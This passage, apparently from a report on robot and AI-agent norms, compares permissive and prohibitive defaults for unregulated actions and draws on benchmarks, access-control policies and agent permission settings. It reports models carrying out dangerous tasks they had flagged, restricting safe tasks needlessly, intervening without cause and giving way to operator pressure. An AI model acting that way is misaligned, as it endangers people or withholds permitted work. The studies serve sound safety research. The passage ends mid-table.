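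The robot then asked up to three randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether it was permitted to do one of six things there: talk loudly, talk quietly, be quiet, listen, watch or walk. Ayub and Wagner set the limit at three questions, which took about ten seconds, to avoid annoying people. An experimenter typed the answers, basing them on earlier studies of human norms.

Pepper stored each answer as a belief interval of the kind described earlier, but with a stronger update. A single "yes" produced [1, 1] and a single "no" produced [0, 0], both of which represent complete certainty. If the answer at the second library contradicted the answer at the first, the interval widened to [0, 0.5] or [0.5, 1], depending on the order of the answers. For talking quietly in libraries, a "no" followed by a "yes" gave [0, 0.5], although one answer of each kind ought to leave the robot equally unsure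 in either order.

Five kinds of place and six actions make 30 combinations, and the ten visits allowed 30 questions. By the end, Pepper had intervals for 24 combinations and blanks for the other six, such as walking in a kitchen. Six of the 24 intervals record conflicting answers and took two questions each. The other 18 took at least one each, which accounts for all 30 questions. So whenever Pepper asked about the same action in two places of the same kind, it got two different answers. The other 18 intervals all express complete certainty, but each rests on one answer from one room. A ward robot should therefore store the room along with the answer, and be cautious about applying the answer to other rooms of the same kind.

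Pepper's blanks represent missing information more accurately than Baxter's assumption that everything else is allowed, but they don't determine what Pepper does. Ayub and Wagner left the part of the program that would choose actions to future work, so Pepper has no default for actions it has not asked about.

Pepper also lacks the evidence that pedagogical sampling relies on, because it picked the topics of its questions at random, as in the last row of the earlier table. A "no" about talking loudly therefore does not suggest that the experimenter would have allowed the other actions. If anything, several "no" answers in a row suggest that the place is strict.

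A recent benchmark, *NormGym* (2026), tests learning with even less instruction. It has 50 arbitrary local norms that an agent could not have known beforehand and has to learn from how others react. Like answers to questions, reactions are limited to the actions that happen to come up, so they provide little evidence about actions nobody has tried.

### Inferring a default for each topic

Baxter and Pepper each lack something the other has. Baxter acts on a default but gives general permissions no weight in choosing it, while Pepper records permissions but has no default. A robot could combine their methods as follows:

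1. Along with each rule's wording, speaker and time, store its kind (permission, prohibition or obligation) and whether the speaker volunteered it, answered the robot's question or was reacting to something the robot did.
2. Group the rules by topic, such as lifts or patients' rooms. Treat a permission that makes an exception to a prohibition as part of that prohibition.
3. For each topic, look only at the rules that people volunteered. If these are all prohibitions, infer a permissive default for the topic. If they are all permissions, infer a prohibitive one. Apply either default only to actions that the speaker knew the robot could perform.
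4. Ask if the volunteered rules are mixed, if they are all obligations, if there are none, or if a wrong guess could hurt or wrong someone.
5. Store the answer as a norm, and keep inferred defaults separate from anything that a person has said.

Exceptions need special treatment in the second step because they would otherwise distort the count. R3 is worded as a permission, but it only makes an exception to R1, so it is not evidence that all other rooms are closed.

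For mixed rules, the robot could do what participants in the experiments tended to do and treat unmentioned actions as allowed. Asking the teacher is better, because the participants only tended that way. The robot should also ask about obligations, because the adults were so divided about them.

Under *LUDIUS*, the benchmark of everyday encounters, a robot given an ambiguous instruction may either ask first or make one low-risk, reversible attempt and undo it if someone objects. Acting first suits small matters such as where to park a trolley, but not disclosures, which the robot can't take back, or anything that happens when nobody is there to object.

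The procedure will sometimes conflict with a default based on the kind of act, such as the one Olson and colleagues recommend for sharing information about a user. If a patient says only "don't tell my brother about my diagnosis, and don't tell my boss", the wording suggests that the robot may tell everybody else, which few patients would mean. Under the fourth step, the robot has to ask regardless of the wording, because a disclosure can wrong someone.

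### The ward's four rules

R1 to R4 are a mix of one prohibition, one obligation and two permissions. If the robot treated them as a single topic and followed the tendency seen in the experiments, it would infer a permissive default for everything, including recording. The procedure gives more sensible results.

| Topic | Rules | What the wording suggests | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
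| Patients' rooms | R1, with R3 as an exception | Awake patients' rooms are open | Confirm this once, and ask about isolation rooms |
| Lifts | R4 | Other lifts are closed | Use the staff lift, and ask if it breaks down |
| Deliveries | R2 | Nothing definite | Ask whether it may carry items that are not on the list |
| Furniture | None | Nothing | Ask before moving the chair |
| Recording | None | Nothing | Record nothing unless the privacy officer allows it |

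The first two rows explain why the ward's norms show signs of both defaults. R1 lists rooms to avoid, and R4 lists a lift to use.

The robot should still treat these inferences as tentative. Each rests on a single rule and its exceptions, whereas people in the experiments learned two rules of the same kind and, in the adult version, knew there were no others. The barns also clearly belonged to one topic. On a ward, somebody has to decide whether rooms and lifts are separate topics or both count as "places the robot may go". If they count as one topic, the rules are mixed again and the robot has to ask.

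A builder can avoid much of this guesswork by having the robot ask one more question at the end of each lesson. After the sister has explained the lifts, the robot could ask, "Is the staff lift the only one I may use, or may I use any lift you haven't ruled out?" Her answer takes a few seconds and gives the robot a closing rule for lifts in her own words.

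## How each default fails and how to test for it

The sister's answer would set the robot's default for lifts, but the robot could still go wrong because a default treats every action it covers the same way, including actions nobody had in mind. Permissive and prohibitive defaults fail in different ways and leave different traces, which a tester can look for before an accident happens.

### When a permissive default allows too much

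The simplest failure is a harmful action that nobody thought to forbid. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) presents eleven laboratory and household tasks built around such omissions. In each, a person gives a robot arm an ordinary instruction that something in the scene makes dangerous to carry out. In one, the robot has to light a candle, but a cotton curtain hangs a few centimetres above the wick. In another, it has to move a knife off a chopping board when the only free surface is a child's toy box. The household's notes mention neither hazard.

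A tester would see an accident without a rule violation, and the default would be the only logged reason for allowing the action. Adding a prohibition then would prevent only later accidents. A prohibition on an effect, such as leaving sharp things within a child's reach, covers many actions at once, but the software then has to predict effects. Vague reminders do not replace that ability. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four robot control policies and found that 23.90% of all runs completed the task but broke its safety requirement. A general safety reminder in the prompt helped only slightly, and a prompt written for the particular scenario made the results worse overall.

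A builder can also take away the robot's ability to do harm. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a home where a robot can control devices such as the stove and the water main. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran the robot, it shut off the water after somebody had only spilled a watering can. It passed that test once the researchers cut its connection to the devices, but then it could not have shut off the water for a real leak.

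Sometimes the norm base forbids an action, but the robot checks it under a different description. One of Alt's operators asks for a beaker to be rinsed because she needs it clean. The beaker holds live *Staphylococcus aureus*, so rinsing it sends the bacteria down the drain. A norm against "discarding cultures in the sink" will not stop a planner that looks up "rinse the beaker". Similarly, a ward robot with a long arm could comply with the wording of R1 by staying in the corridor and reaching through the doorway to put a dose beside a sleeping patient.

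The symptom is that two commands with the same physical result get different verdicts. A tester can provoke it by describing the result of each prohibited action in several other ways. Alt suggests fixing this with a monitor that checks each pour or placement against the laboratory's records, which someone must then keep accurate. In Alt's simulator, each liquid has a tag for the substance it represents, and pouring transfers the tag to the new vessel, but real cups have no such tags. If the monitor blocks everything unlabelled, the robot in effect has a prohibitive default for objects.

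A sequence of actions can also be harmful even when each step is allowed. Tipping bleach into a waste beaker is routine, but it releases chlorine gas if an earlier step put acid there. Suppose the robot on the ward may open doors and may sound its arrival chime in the corridor. If it opens a sleeping patient's door and then sounds the chime, it wakes the patient without entering the room. The log shows only permitted actions, but the result is what R1 was meant to prevent.

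*ToolGuardian* (2026), a system that checks how software agents use their tools, treats combinations of actions as the hard part. Without its reasoning about combinations, it still judged single actions correctly but failed to block sequences that it should have blocked. One fix is to write rules about sequences. In the policy language of *Sapien* (2026), for instance, a rule can allow an agent to send email only after reading the inbox. A ward could likewise forbid the chime while a sleeping patient's door is open.

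Rules about sequences of actions require the robot to remember what it has done, and the people who write them have far more cases to consider. Two hundred actions make 40,000 ordered pairs and eight million ordered triples, including those that repeat an action. Nobody can review that many, so a tester should start with sequences whose steps involve the same person, object or piece of information.

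### When a prohibitive default blocks too much

R2 requires the robot to deliver medication, but no norm permits it to move a chair in its way or enter an awake patient's room, so a prohibitive default forbids both actions. The tester finds the robot standing still, the delivery overdue, and many blocked actions in the log.

People who act for others face the same gap. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a principal's instructions may not state the agent's full authority. For example, an agent told to send a document by overnight mail has to choose a carrier and a price. If the agent spends $150, which is $50 more than authorized, the agent has to pay the $50.

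A rule like the one for English public bodies would fix this by permitting the robot to do whatever is incidental to fulfilling an obligation. Somebody must set limits on that permission, because if every way of speeding up a delivery counts as incidental, R2 permits the robot to push anything aside. A limit comparable to a public body's spending limit might be that the robot may move only empty chairs on wheels, and only within the corridor.

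The second failure under this default is not helping in an emergency. Suppose a patient has fallen in a room that the robot has no permission to enter, and no norm lets it call for help. The robot breaks no rule by rolling past. The log may show nothing unusual, so the tester has to stage emergencies to find this failure. The fix is to give the robot standing permission for emergency actions, such as calling staff or entering a room where someone has fallen.

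Permission alone does not make a robot help, so these norms should include obligations. In HomeLoop, Google's Gemma 4 31B made only one of 20 required emergency calls, although it was instructed to help the residents. Changing the default would not fix a robot that is permitted to call for help but never does.

Emergency norms can make a robot act on false alarms. GPT-6 Astra switched off the stove or the water in all six cases where the hazard was real, but also in all eight where the alarm was faulty or had a harmless cause. The norm can require the robot to take a quick look first if there is time. In one of the tasks, a pan catches fire 170 seconds after the alarm, and the models that took a picture before intervening typically did so within 17 to 25 seconds. There is less time to check when a patient has stopped breathing.

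### Requests for approval and the permissions that end them

A robot can avoid both failures by asking for approval, but then it may ask constantly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated software assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action. Another group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules.

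Asking did not protect this second group well. When the assistant asked them about the excess actions, they approved 133 of 199 requests (67%), compared with 40% in the group that decided everything case by case. The rates are not fully comparable, because people in the second group saw a request only where their own rules called for one. Still, they had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that the assistant carried out for them.

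On a ward, the symptoms are many requests, quick answers and hardly any refusals. One fix is for the robot to look before it asks. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes that an agent may act if, for each claim the action relies on, the agent has observed that it holds, the user has settled it, or the agent tells the user about it while the action can still be undone. If a nurse asks for "the wheelchair" and the robot sees only one, it can fetch it. If there are two, it can ask, or bring one and mention the other. Looking takes time, though, and telling someone afterwards can't undo a disclosure or an injury.

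Some robots ask too many questions because of how they measure confidence. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) studies a gate that decides whether a robot should execute, question or refuse an instruction. One version asked a language model to classify each instruction ten times and relied on the vote. With two of six model configurations, this version never executed a clear instruction, because a unanimous vote always gave the same confidence, which was below the level needed to act. The final gate added graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, which removed the problem on every test set. It also executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, but it needed eleven model responses per decision instead of one.

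The content of the robot's request for permission also matters. When a robot in SayDo declined a dangerous task, the operator reassured it without giving any new information about the hazard, and pressed further if that failed. Models that had at first declined gave way in 22% of cases when they controlled the robot step by step. Alt suggests that an override should explicitly acknowledge the specific hazard. "May I move this chair? A patient may be using it for support" is therefore better than "May I continue?", though it takes longer to read and works only if the robot has noticed the hazard.

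Eventually, someone tires of the requests and adds the permission "the robot may move furniture". That permission also covers the chair a patient leans on, so the failures of a permissive default return. They are now harder to find because the log records a norm as the reason for the action. A tester should look for permissions that someone added after a burst of requests and now account for many different actions.

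Old permissions can also stay in force after the person who gave them has changed their mind. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software that runs an AI agent's commands, lists an old "always allow" that overrides a newer prohibition among the failures to guard against. The proposed fix is to check prohibitions first, which the harness it describes does not yet do in every case. On the ward, this order would make R3 useless unless the builder wrote R3's exception into R1. A builder can also limit a broad permission to one corridor or one month, but this leads to more requests when the permission runs out.

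### What recent experiments measured

These experiments show how often current systems wrongly act or wrongly hold back when their instructions do not settle what to do. None of them isolates the effect of the default, because none ran the same robot in the same scenes and changed only the rule for unregulated actions.

SayDo has the most useful design for this purpose because each dangerous task has a harmless twin. In the twin of the knife task, the robot moves a wooden spoon. Alt ran six models through 11,480 episodes, in settings that ranged from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. The models took the dangerous action in 14% of episodes in chat and 47% in the simulator. Three models with downloadable weights accounted for the increase, and one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10%, but they left 20% and 28%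 of the harmless tasks unfinished when controlling the robot step by step. Failed robot movements explain some of those cases.

In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the models flagged the danger before acting. After pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid, DeepSeek told the operator, "The run sheet asks for exactly this, so I carried it out." By that reasoning, an instruction permits whatever carrying it out involves. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models acted on a permissive default or read the order too broadly.

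*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for 16 models on 1,632 tasks in generated scenes. A model had to proceed, refuse, ask for clarification or add safety constraints. In tasks that unfolded over several images, it could also recover from a failure or hand over to a person. The table gives error rates for some of the models on the single-image tasks.

| Model | Proceeded when it should not have | Restricted a safe task |
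|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| RoboBrain2.0-3B | 1.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 7.0% | 17.4% |

A test that counted only dangerous actions would rank RoboBrain2.0-3B first, although that model restricts nearly every safe task. Safety training improved Qwen's results on single images but raised its rate of needless restriction in the longer tasks from 47.4% to 71.9%. Cui and colleagues count some requests for clarification and some added precautions as needless restrictions, so these rates include more than refusals.

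In HomeLoop, an alarm or message wakes the robot, which must work out what the situation requires. Six models each attempted 20 tasks twice. They failed 122 of the 240 episodes, and 42 of those failures involved a forbidden intervention and 16 a missed one. Smaller intrusions are also common. In *LUDIUS*, the benchmark of everyday encounters, about 40% of the leading systems' failures in tasks about stepping in came from offering unwanted help or joining a conversation that did not include the robot.

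Some robots act even when they are given an impossible command. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) gave such commands to two versions of GR00T, a model that turns images and instructions into movements. Neither version held still in any of 400 episodes, and the two versions completed some other task in the scene in 61% and 73% of episodes. To give such a robot a prohibitive default, a builder has to add separate software that can stop a command from reaching the model.

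The largest contrast between silence and an explicit ban comes from software agents. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory still held revoked instructions. The agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when no rule in the prompt opposed it, and in 12.9% when a rule prohibited it. But the two groups of trials used different scenarios, and the revoked instructions may have encouraged the action.

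Simulation seems good enough for a first controlled experiment. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that models refused 19% of requests when they controlled a simulated arm and 18% in 612 trials with a real one, though the requests themselves were harmful. To isolate the default, a researcher could give a robot SayDo's paired tasks and a fixed list of norms, and vary only whether it is told that "anything these rules do not mention is allowed" or "anything they do not permit is forbidden". *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) includes a similar prompt, which allows the robot to abstain when acting would be unsafe or unjustified but does not state a default for actions that the rules omit.

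### Running the same norms under both defaults

A builder does not have to wait for that experiment to see what the default does in a particular norm base:

1. List the robot's actions, each with the situation in which it might occur. "Enter a room" needs separate entries for sleeping and awake patients.
2. Run every entry through the norm base under a permissive default and save the verdicts.
3. Change only the default, run the list again and extract every verdict that differs.
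4. Have people who know the ward judge whether each action on that shorter list is acceptable.

The third step is easy if the software stores the default as a setting. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a policy language in which one line sets the default, for example to prohibit whatever the policy does not explicitly permit.

Suppose the list has 200 entries. The norms forbid 30, explicitly permit 50 and leave 120 unregulated, and the reviewers find 12 of those 120 unacceptable.

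| Entries | Number | Permissive default | Prohibitive default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 30 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Explicitly permitted | 50 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Unregulated and acceptable | 108 | Allowed | Wrongly blocked |
| Unregulated and unacceptable | 12 | Wrongly allowed | Blocked |

The permissive default makes 12 mistakes and the prohibitive one makes 108. One disclosed diagnosis may matter more than a hundred needless stops, so these totals alone don't determine which default is better. The builder can use the count to identify which actions to weigh.

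The reviewers should check all 120 entries. If they checked a random 30, they would expect to find only three of the 12 unacceptable actions. They would very probably learn that the permissive default has a problem, but they would miss most of the dangerous entries.

If the builder then adds 12 prohibitions and 108 permissions, or fewer norms that cover the same entries, the two runs should agree on everything. The test is worth repeating after each change to the norms or the robot's software. For example, if an update adds ten skills that no norm covers, the two runs will differ in ten new places.

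The list of differences can be longer than the list of unregulated actions, because the defaults can also disagree about regulated ones. Under the rules of Olson and colleagues, for example, they disagreed about moving a wheeled chair in bay 4, an action that four norms covered. The reviewers should mark such cases separately, because the norms need clarifying whichever default the builder prefers.

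The comparison cannot reveal a bad norm. For example, if R1 keeps the robot out of a room filling with smoke, both runs give the same wrong verdict. It also cannot reveal problems with actions that are missing from the list, so the tester should enter several rewordings of each prohibited action and a separate entry for each risky pair of steps. The list should also include cases where a sensor reading is missing, because the program may treat the missing reading as a fact.

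The robot itself also needs to be tested, since a correct verdict does not guarantee correct behaviour. The test should cover more than one ward, because behaviour can vary between settings. In both of HomeLoop's main runs of the cooking task, Gemma left the resident's stove on, but it switched the stove off in seven of the eight other homes where the researchers repeated the task.

### Checking that the robot can do what it must

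The comparison judges actions one by one, so a tester needs another check for obligations. Inclezan's warnings about obligations to do something forbidden or unregulated cover the required action itself. They do not cover the steps that lead to it. Consider a listed dose for a patient who is awake, under a prohibitive default:

| Step | Relevant norm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Roll along the corridor | None | Forbidden |
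| Take the staff lift | R4 | Permitted |
| Move the chair | None | Forbidden |
| Enter the patient's room | None | Forbidden |
| Deliver the dose | R2, with the link from obligation to permission | Permitted |

The delivery passes Inclezan's check, yet the robot cannot leave the pharmacy. A tester can find such cases by running the planner on each obligation, in each situation where it applies, with only permitted actions allowed. If no plan exists, the planner should look for one with the fewest unregulated actions, as in Meyer and Inclezan's cautious mode. Those unregulated actions are candidates for new permissions. In this example they are rolling, entering and moving the chair, unless a clear corridor leads to the same room.

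If there is still no plan, a prohibition is blocking it. This happens with a routine dose for a sleeping patient if the planner knows that delivering the dose means entering the room. No default can fix this, so the staff must change R1 or R2.

The check requires someone to describe the ward, the robot's movements and their effects in enough detail for planning. If the description omits the fact that chairs can block corridors, the planner will report that every delivery is possible. Checking whether a permitted plan is fast enough also requires the obligation to have a deadline.

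### Why more rules cannot finish the job

Reviewers can judge all 200 entries because the list is finite. Some robots also write and run their own programs, and there is no limit to the programs they could write. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no checkable list can then contain all the safe programs and no unsafe ones.

"Checkable" means that a machine can verify in finite time the evidence for putting a program on the list. A violation of a rule like "never do X" can be verified this way. If a program does X at step 500, a checker can confirm it by running the program for 500 steps. But 500 steps without X don't show that the program is safe, because it might do X at step 501.

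A cleverer checker could often find a proof of safety by reading the code, but it cannot do so for every safe program. The argument takes three steps:

1. Take any computation and write a program that runs it, then does X if the computation finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes.
2. If a checkable list contained all and only the safe programs, it could be used to confirm, for any computation that never finishes, that it never does.
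3. Waiting already confirms that a computation finishes when it does. Together, the two methods would decide for every computation whether it finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and does X if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that there is no such number, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Runs of up to a million steps all appeared safe, but no run, however long, could prove the program safe.

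With a prohibitive default and a checkable list of safe programs, the robot will always block some safe programs, because adding rules extends the list but never completes it. With a permissive default, a checkable list of unsafe programs can in principle be complete, but the search for evidence that a program is unsafe may never end. The robot therefore cannot assume a program is safe just because it has found no such evidence by the time it has to decide.

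Rules such as "always answer eventually" and "never let the output depend on a secret" are harder still, because there can be no complete, checkable list of either the programs that comply or the programs that don't.

A builder can still get useful guarantees by limiting how long programs run or which programs the robot accepts. If each program may run for only a fixed number of steps, a checker can run it in isolation for that many steps and see whether it does X, though the test may take as long as the program. Or the robot can accept only programs of a simple form that it can prove safe. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's core, works this way and rejects some safe programs as a result.

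The wording of a rule can help too. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a program meets by visibly doing something, such as calling an audit function before it writes any data. On the ward, one such rule is "check in with the charge nurse before the first delivery of the shift", because a finite log can establish that the robot complied. No finite log can establish compliance with "check in before every delivery", because that rule covers all future deliveries.

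The theorem concerns guarantees for every possible program, and ordinary programs are usually easier to check. Pérez-Acle found that about 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all of them. The theorem does not apply to a ward robot with a fixed set of skills and a limit on how long it may run them. That robot's rules may still be incomplete, but only because nobody has listed or reviewed some of its actions.

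## Choosing a default for each class of action

A robot's builder can reduce the number of actions that nobody has listed or reviewed, but some will remain, and the robot needs a default for them. To choose one, the builder has to weigh how often the robot would wrongly allow or wrongly forbid an action, and how bad each mistake would be.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Three numbers describe an unregulated action:

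- *p* is the chance that the action is unacceptable.
- *H* is the harm if the robot does it when it is unacceptable.
- *B* is the loss if the robot holds back when it is acceptable.

The robot's expected loss is *pH* if it acts, as it does under a permissive default, and (1 − *p*)*B* if it holds back, as it does under a prohibitive one. The permissive default is better when *pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which simplifies to *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

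This threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *B*. It is 0.5 if they are equal and 0.1 if *H* is nine times *B*. In the earlier example of a reviewed list, 12 of 120 unregulated entries were unacceptable, so *p* was 0.1. Assuming that every entry comes up equally often, a permissive default for the whole list would be better only if the average harm were less than nine times the average loss.

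The robot can also ask someone. If the answer is always right, the only losses are those caused by asking, such as the nurse's time and the delay. Asking is then best when the total of these losses is less than both *pH* and (1 − *p*)*B*. The next table applies this comparison to two actions on the ward, using invented numbers in arbitrary units.

| | Moving the chair | Recording a conversation |
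|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is unacceptable, *p* | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Harm if done wrongly, *H* | 10 | 50 |
| Loss if withheld wrongly, *B* | 4 | 1 |
| Expected loss from acting, *pH* | 0.5 | 30 |
| Expected loss from holding back, (1 − *p*)*B* | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Threshold for *p* | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Better default | Permissive | Prohibitive |
| Ask if a question costs less than | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The robot should go to less trouble to ask about recording than to ask about a chair. Almost nothing is lost if it doesn't record, so even a correct answer cannot help much, and the robot should usually leave the microphone off without asking.

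People sometimes approve unacceptable actions, which brings back part of the harm that asking was meant to prevent. If they approve a fraction *e* of unacceptable actions, asking adds *p* × *e* × *H* to the expected loss. In Yan's experiment, people with standing rules approved 67% of the excess actions they were asked about. At that rate, the expected loss from asking about recording would be about 20 units, compared with 0.4 for never recording. Even if the question itself added no loss, asking would be better than never recording only if the person wrongly approved fewer than about 1 in 75 unacceptable recordings. Asking about the chair would still be worthwhile at the 67% rate if the question itself added a loss of less than about 0.17.

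Programmers seem to approve most requests too. *How to Configure Claude Code Permissions*, a vendor's guide, says Anthropic found that developers approve 93% of the prompts from its programming agent. That figure alone does not show how many approvals were wrong, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The builder often has no good estimate of *p*, but only needs to know whether it is above or below the threshold. If reviewers look at nine typical cases of moving a chair and find all of them acceptable, the builder can be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.29. Being equally confident that *p* is below the threshold for recording would take 152 acceptable cases in a row, so the builder can let the robot move chairs on much less evidence.

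An average can also combine cases that the robot could tell apart. Suppose one blocking chair in ten has somebody within reach, and moving those chairs is unacceptable 41% of the time, compared with 1% for the rest. The overall rate is still 5%, so the rule lets the robot move every chair. If the robot instead checks for people and leaves the chairs that have somebody nearby, its expected loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 per chair. It can then move the other chairs and ask only about those with somebody nearby, where a correct answer is worth up to 2.4 units.

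When an action can cause irreversible harm, the builder learns from a mistake only after the damage is permanent. The builder should therefore use the worst plausible harm for *H* instead of the average, and forbid the action by default if nobody can put a sensible limit on that harm.

The better default also depends on how soon people notice a mistake. Suppose an action has the same numbers as in the chair example, but staff correct a wrong refusal after one occurrence and a wrong permission only after twenty. The expected loss from acting rises to 10, while the loss from holding back stays at 3.8, so the better default changes from permissive to prohibitive.

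Perhaps the rule's most serious fault is that it adds up losses that fall on different people. If 100 members of staff each gain one unit from a recording, *B* becomes 100 and the threshold rises to 0.67. The rule then allows the recording, although it is more likely than not to wrong the patient. The staff cannot consent on the patient's behalf, however many of them benefit. The builder should therefore apply the rule only where the same people bear both losses, or where those who bear the harm have accepted the arrangement.

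### A default for lethal force

The ethical governor, a software component for armed robots, has one of the strictest defaults that anyone has built. Researchers at Georgia Tech demonstrated it in 2009 in simulated missions with an uncrewed aircraft. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the parts that carry it out, and it lets a lethal action through only if all of these conditions hold:

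1. The robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has assumed responsibility.
2. The robot has identified the target with sufficient certainty.
3. No active prohibition from the laws of war or the rules of engagement applies.
4. At least one active obligation requires lethal force.
5. The software finds a weapon and a release position that violate no prohibition and keep the expected collateral damage acceptable for a target of that importance.

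Otherwise the governor blocks the lethal action, tells the planning software which constraint failed, and the robot continues its mission.

The fourth condition is stricter than a prohibitive default, under which an explicit permission would be enough. The governor stores only prohibitions and obligations, so nobody can give it a norm that merely permits it to fire. In one demonstration, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because of a prohibition on attacking cultural property, which included the cemetery. In another, an obligation to engage enemy convoys applied. The software found a release position that spared a nearby hospital and an apartment building, although the strike might have killed the people in a taxi.

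The governor is less strict about facts. The prohibition that protected the cemetery applies only if the software has evidence that the target is near a cultural landmark. If a map omits a landmark and the program assumes that unrecorded landmarks do not exist, the prohibition does not apply. The second condition does not help, because it concerns the target's identity, not its surroundings.

Arkin, whose laboratory developed the governor, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot can be cautious when it is unsure of a target because it does not need to protect itself. This lowers *B* in the cost rule, but not to zero, since soldiers or civilians may be relying on the robot to stop an attack. Similarly, when a ward robot delays a dose, the patient bears the loss even though the robot loses nothing.

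In the later paper *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose simulating many variants of a mission, including the convoy scenario, and scoring the weapon's legal and ethical readiness. A hospital could simulate many blocked corridors in the same way to estimate how often such a system goes wrong, though the estimate would be only as good as the range of corridors simulated.

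### Open and closed policies in computer security

Designers of computer security systems faced the same choice long before designers of robots did. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati, in *Access Control*, describe access control as checking every request for a system's resources and data and deciding whether to grant it. In this field, the prohibitive default is called a closed policy, which refuses every request that no rule authorises, and the permissive default is called an open policy, which grants every request that no rule prohibits.

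Security specialists generally recommend the closed policy, or "fail-safe defaults", which E. Glaser suggested in 1965. In a large system, somebody will overlook some of the files, and it is safer if those files stay closed. Mistakes in the rules are also easier to detect when they wrongly refuse access, because a user soon complains, whereas normal use may never reveal a mistake that wrongly grants it.

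The argument about overlooked files applies fully to robots, but the argument about detection holds only where somebody is waiting for the robot to act. A nurse will report that a delivery has not arrived, but if the robot rolls past a patient who has fallen, there might be nobody to report it.

One policy does not have to cover everything. Jajodia et al. note that most authorisation models have a single built-in policy, usually the closed one, although the need for protection can vary dramatically within one system. On the ward, for example, medical records need more protection than corridors.

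### Permission files in robot software

Many robots run on ROS 2, a framework in which programs called nodes exchange messages on named channels called topics. ROS 2 usually runs on top of DDS, a messaging standard that includes rules about which program may use which topic. In ROS 2's *Setting access controls*, a node called "talker" has a file that allows it to publish on the topic "chatter" and a few housekeeping topics. The file ends with a default of DENY, so the node fails to launch if someone tries to start it with a different topic in place of "chatter".

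The software tries the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. If none does, it applies the default. According to *Access control configuration*, from the manual of one DDS implementation, the default is to deny if the file doesn't state one. A builder can set it to ALLOW instead. A workshop exercise from ZettaScale, which makes an alternative to DDS called Zenoh, allows every message by default and then blocks "chatter" on the wireless connection.

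The order of the rules determines whether exceptions work. Suppose a builder denies a node all camera topics but wants to let it use the corridor camera. In a DDS file, the builder can put the permission for the corridor camera above the general ban. *ROS 2 Access Control Policies* (White and Fazzari, 2019) describes a higher-level format that does not allow this, because any denial overrides any permission and the software that converts the format to a DDS file puts the denials first. That format suits a broad permission with a few prohibited exceptions. For a ban with an exception, like R1 and R3, the builder has to narrow the ban.

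In ROS 2, a file that denies by default has no effect until someone turns on the security features, which ship turned off. Even then, a node with missing or faulty files launches without protection unless the builder sets a second option to "Enforce". Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*, explains that the designers wanted to keep the freedom to experiment that made the framework popular. That choice is sensible in a laboratory, but a hospital can have carefully written prohibitive files and still run a permissive system if it leaves these settings unchanged.

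The standard has also had trouble with defaults inside permissions. In an early version, a permission that did not mention partitions, which are named subdivisions of the message traffic, covered all of them. *Default permissions for partitions are too broad* (2015), from OMG, the body that maintains DDS, warned that users could allow things by accident. The published standard limits such a permission to the unnamed partition. On a ward, "You may enter rooms" has the same weakness if it covers every room because it doesn't specify any.

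A later complaint, OMG's *check_remote_participant when default is ALLOW*, concerned a check that looked for explicit permissions and overlooked a default of ALLOW. It led to OMG's *Built-in Access Control* (2018), which took up whether every file should have to state its default. OMG resolved that issue for version 1.2, the current standard, published as *DDS Security* (2026). Whatever the standard requires, a builder can avoid the confusion by always stating the default.

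DDS can also treat classes differently. A separate "governance" file specifies, for each group of topics, whether the software checks permissions. Checked topics can follow a prohibitive default, while the others are open. The software applies the first entry that matches a topic, so no topic can fall into two groups, and a final entry that matches everything covers the remaining topics.

These files control messages, not physical actions. A node that may send driving commands may send any driving command, so the files cannot keep the robot out of a sleeping patient's room while letting it drive in the corridor. They work much better for restricting recording. If no node has permission to receive sound from the microphone, the robot's programs cannot get the sound through that channel, regardless of what the norm base permits.

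### Settings for agents run by language models

The builder of software that runs on a language model can write the default into the model's instructions or have ordinary software check each action before it happens. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, written instructions affect what the model tries to do, but only the permission settings change what the software lets it do. In the *SafeStage* tests, a general safety reminder in the prompt helped robots only slightly, which is a reason not to rely on written instructions alone.

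Claude Code has rules that allow a tool, deny it, or require Claude Code to ask the user first. A separate mode sets the default for requests that no rule covers. The table lists four of the modes as the documentation describes them in 2026.

| Mode | A request that no rule covers |
|---|---|
| Manual | A person reviews it |
| Accept edits | The software approves file operations and passes other requests on for a decision |
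| Don't ask | The software refuses anything it would otherwise have asked about |
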